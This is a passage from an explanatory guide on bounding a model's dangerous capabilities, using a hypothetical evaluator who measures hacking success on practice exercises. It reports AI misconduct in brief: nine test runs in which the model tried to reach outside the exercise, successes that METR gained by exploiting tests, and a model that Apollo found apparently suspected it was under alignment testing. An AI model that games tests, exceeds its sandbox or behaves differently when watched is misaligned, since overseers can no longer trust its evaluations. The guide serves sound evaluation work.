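people. If 6.6 per cent succeed with the internet alone, as in the laboratory trial, detecting a doubling to 13.2 per cent takes about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Researchers can manage with fewer if they record progress through intermediate steps, though a person who gets halfway to a virus hasn't made one.

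Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. Even a clear result wouldn't translate directly into harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. Their estimate is only opinion, but a smaller increase in outbreaks than in laboratory success seems sensible, because an attacker needs more than success in the laboratory.

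### Checking the evaluator's 39 per cent

The evaluator has $4,310 left and starts with the saved transcripts. In 108 of the 117 successful test runs, the first flag the model submitted was correct, so counting only first answers lowers the success rate only slightly, from 39 to 36 per cent. She then traces where each flag first appeared in the logs. In nine runs the model tried to reach something outside the exercise, but every correct flag came from the intended target.

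Five of the test exercises resemble puzzles with published solutions. The evaluator changes their keys, file names and layouts, then runs both versions of each exercise five times, which costs $500. The model succeeds in 22 of 25 runs on the originals and 20 of 25 on the altered versions. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain its success on these exercises, though she could have missed a small effect.

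Next she installs free intrusion-detection software on the practice systems and tells the model that a serious alert will end the run. She then runs each of the 60 test exercises once more, at a total cost of $600. The model finds 15 flags, or 25 per cent. Assuming the effect of monitoring varies between exercises as much as the effect of her new set-up did, the 95 per cent interval for the 14-point drop is roughly 4 to 24 points.

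Finally, she pays two programmers with no security training $500 each to use the model through a publicly available agent, and the runs cost another $400. Each programmer tries the same 20 test exercises, and together they succeed in 13 of 40 attempts, about 33 per cent. Her own set-up succeeded in 41 per cent of its runs on those exercises. With so few attempts, the difference of about 8 points has a margin of error of about 15 points, so she can't tell how much her scaffold contributed.

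She can't afford an uplift trial with the remaining $1,810. Her claim that the group could not get past 40 per cent is about exercises without monitoring, so the 25 per cent result doesn't support it. That result does suggest she should expect fewer successful break-ins at companies that monitor their networks than the original score implies.

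## Turning the score into a bound and a report

The evaluator must now say whether her results support her claim that the criminal group could not get the model to solve more than 40 per cent of exercises like hers. On the 60 test exercises, the model succeeded in 39 per cent of single attempts, with an interval of 28 to 50 per cent. It solved 34 of the exercises, or 57 per cent, at least once in five runs, with an interval of 44 to 68 per cent. Reporting only the single-attempt score, which is one point below her threshold, would be careless.

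### From a score to a threshold

"We obtained this score" describes runs that somebody made. "The model stays below this threshold" also covers runs that nobody has made, by people with other prompts and perhaps a year from now. In its 2024 protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR gets from one to the other by adding an adjustment for what more elicitation or training might achieve, and only then comparing the score with the threshold. If *U* is the upper end of the score's interval, *m* the safety margin and *T* the threshold, the evaluator needs

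*U* + *m* < *T*.

This supports her claim only if *m* is at least as large as the gap between her set-up and the best one the group could devise. The exercises must also resemble the attacks she worries about, and *T* must be low enough that a model scoring below it does little harm.

If the interval includes the threshold, METR tells evaluators to rerun all the tasks until it no longer does, or else to treat the model as above the threshold. Evaluators have to correct for stopping early, because testing until the result looks good will sometimes succeed by luck. More runs would not be enough to support the evaluator's claim, since even unlimited runs on the same 60 exercises would leave an interval reaching to about 49 per cent. With her present interval, she would have needed a score below 29 per cent with no margin, or below 19 per cent with a margin of 10 points.

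A margin in percentage points also means different things at different scores. METR therefore sorts tasks into levels, each with tasks four times as long as the last, and adds up the model's success rates across the levels to get *L*. It converts this into a time horizon of

*H* = 4^*L* / 60 hours.

On this scale, better elicitation that adds half a level doubles the horizon, wherever the model started.

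Choosing the threshold is harder. METR said it had no general rule that it felt it could defend for matching scores to precautions. It offered only a "very conservative" bound, under which a model with a horizon of less than one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe. This bound is of little use for today's leading models. METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, calculated somewhat differently, was 11.3 hours.

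### Where the five-to-twentyfold figure comes from

AISI's statement that elicitation can improve performance as much as five to twenty times the training compute looks like a ready-made margin. AISI doesn't name the research behind it, but the same range appears in Epoch AI's summary of a paper from December 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced a measure called compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the help of some technique, and without the technique it would have taken compute *C*′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

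*C*′ / *C*.

In one example, a small model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and submitted the one that a specially trained checker rated highest. It beat a model trained with about 26 times as much compute. Most of the techniques surveyed improved performance by as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and some by as much as using more than 20 times.

Davidson and colleagues used scores from other people's papers, on models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, rather than running experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the techniques also involve further training, which neither the evaluator nor the criminal group can do. Asking a model to think step by step needs only queries and had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, but the evaluator's baseline already includes it.

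There seems to be no newer general estimate. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, still cites Davidson and colleagues for an estimate and calls for better ways to measure such gains.

### Whether the margin carries over

The 2023 paper contains good evidence that a margin from one task can't be applied to another. Google researchers trained PaLM further on carefully cleaned scientific papers. On MATH, a difficult mathematics benchmark, the smallest of the resulting models beat an ordinary PaLM with 67 times as many parameters. On the easier GSM8k, a larger one scored slightly below the same PaLM, which had used only about nine times as much training compute. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to put a single figure on each gain, they got 1,700 for MATH and 5 for GSM8k. They call some of these estimates implausibly high,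 but the direct comparisons also show a wide difference.

A very high figure can also mean that extra training barely improves performance on the task, rather than that the technique helps a lot. The measure may be undefined for agents, because a model without tools can't break into a practice system however much compute went into training it, so there is no *C*′ to compare with. AISI describes current elicitation methods as "poorly transferable across models and tasks".

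Suppose the evaluator used the figure anyway. She would have to convert it into points on her own exercises, and for that she needs to know how many points, *s*, the score gains for every tenfold increase in training compute. A compute-equivalent gain of *G* is then worth

*s* × log₁₀ *G*

points. If *s* is 8, the range of 5 to 20 comes to between 6 and 10 points. If *s* is 25, it comes to between 17 and 33. To estimate *s*, she would need several similar models with known training compute, which developers of closed models often keep secret. She would also count some gains twice, since her 39 per cent already includes a scaffold, tools and a prompt search.

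Her own results are a better guide because they come from this model and these exercises. Her elicitation added 9 points on the test set, and the last doubling of the token budget added 5 points in development. If another team could repeat both gains, a margin of 14 points would be about right. That is a guess, because a second round of improvements may well add less than the first.

Developers can also build the margin into the pass mark. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 Anthropic policy under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and reached a threshold if it passed half the tasks. The evaluator's model succeeded at least once in five runs on more than half of her exercises, so it would probably have reached such a threshold. Developers have not always explained how they chose their margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)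 gave one developer 25 per cent for its explanation of how its assessments allow for later improvements, and asked for the method behind its "safety buffer".

The evaluator should give any margin an expiry date and name the actor it covers. Goemans and colleagues consider the absolute ceiling of a model's ability "an increasingly elusive target" and would ask instead what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time. They point out that a good scaffold spreads freely once someone has published how to build it. They also warn about actors with special assets, such as a government that knows of undisclosed software flaws, and the evaluator's margin of 14 points does not cover these actors.

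### Signing the result

METR wants evaluators to end by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they believe their safety margin is sufficient. The first declaration means that they don't expect another team to do much better on the test set. METR would ideally check both declarations afterwards, by having a second team try to beat the score and by comparing the projection with what agents later achieve.

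The declaration about easy improvements is weak on its own, because a team that hardly looked for any could sign it in good faith. The second team tests the declaration by looking for improvements itself. It should have the same model version and the same limits as the actor in the claim, so the developer of a closed model has to keep the old version running. The second team should work on development exercises before anyone compares the two set-ups on fresh ones. A gain of 15 points would show that the first team was wrong. If the second team gains nothing, the bound has held against one serious attempt to beat it, though this counts for less if both teams learned their methods from the same papers.

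The evaluator can't honestly sign, because she knows a higher token limit would probably raise the score. She also can't afford a proper second team, since her remaining $1,810 would pay for three passes through the test set but no development work beforehand.

### What the report has to contain

Readers who didn't see the evaluation can judge a bound only if the report shows how hard the evaluator tried to break it. The fullest checklist for such a report is in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts. They wrote it for tests of chemical and biological knowledge but expect much of it to suit tests of hacking too. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators adds the claim, the cost and the checks for cheating to the list. An evaluator could fit most of this into a short table.

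| What to report | The evaluator's entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | A small, competent criminal group with a month, $20,000 and query access |
| Model and access | Helpful-only version, held fixed, with visible reasoning; the developer refused fine-tuning |
| Safeguards | Classifiers off |
| Prompts tried | 20 rewrites, eight of them scored on all 40 selection exercises |
| Budget | Up to 50 million tokens a run; the score was still rising at that limit in development |
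| Runs | Two set-ups, five runs each on 60 exercises |
| Failures | 62 on the first development pass: 20 spurious, 14 trade-offs, 28 real |
| Cheating | Nine test runs reached outside the exercise; no flag came from there |
| Result | 39 per cent in one attempt (28 to 50); 57 per cent within five (44 to 68) |
| Effort | One evaluator, about four weeks, $18,190 |

The evaluator should attach the final prompt and a record of the settings she discarded, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also asks for. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state in advance which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and her dated note of the actor, success rule and cost limit partly does this. They also recommend testing with and without safeguards, because the version with safeguards sometimes scores higher. It did on two tests in OpenAI's report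 on its o1 model, perhaps because training the other version not to refuse had damaged it slightly. The evaluator tested just a helpful-only version, so her report should mention that the version with safeguards may be a little more capable.

She can't publish everything, because her exercises would end up in the training data of later models, and a prompt that makes a model better at hacking is useful to criminals. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing such details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing its statement in the report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological tests makes a similar division, with general findings for the public, full threat models for trusted colleagues, and specific vulnerabilities for private disclosure only.

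### How published reports compare

OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 model shows how a detailed document can still leave a score hard to interpret. Reed (2025) and two co-authors count it among the most thoroughly documented reports of that spring. For one biology test, OpenAI converted a public multiple-choice benchmark into open-ended questions. McCaslin and colleagues accept that this made the test harder and more realistic, but warn that outsiders can't follow such changes unless the developer documents them well. They found that developers' reports often left out basic details of method, though this may have improved since then.

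METR's June 2026 account of GPT-5.6 Sol does better on the items that mattered most to its result. It gives a time horizon for each treatment of cheating, so a reader who disagrees with METR's usual treatment can use another figure. The choice of treatment can change the headline figure a great deal. According to OpenAI, METR's estimate for the earlier GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes gained by exploiting the test.

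Apollo Research also reported a reason to put less trust in one of its own seemingly reassuring results. GPT-5.5 answered test questions correctly even when Apollo gave it a reason to do badly, but Apollo found signs in 52 per cent of those samples that the model suspected its alignment was being tested.

### Two ways to state the result

The evidence supports this statement:

"Without its safeguards, this model solved 57 per cent of 60 practice exercises within five attempts (95 per cent interval 44 to 68), using up to 50 million tokens a run. A small criminal group with $20,000 could probably get it to solve more than 40 per cent of similar exercises."

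This one claims too much:

"The model scored 39 per cent, so it stays below the 40 per cent threshold and would not help criminals break into companies."

The supported statement contradicts the claim she set out to test. It needs no safety margin, because better elicitation could only strengthen it. It assumes that the group can restart a failed attempt, as these exercises allow, and can find a set-up as good as hers. The group could afford the work, since her development, prompt search and test runs of the final set-up cost $10,290 in total, about half its budget.

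The other statement treats a lower bound as an upper bound. It leaves out an interval that reaches 50 per cent, and it counts only single attempts although the group could make five. It also applies results from practice exercises to real companies. The model did find fewer flags when she added monitoring, but it still succeeded in a quarter of those runs, and she never measured what the criminals could do without the model.
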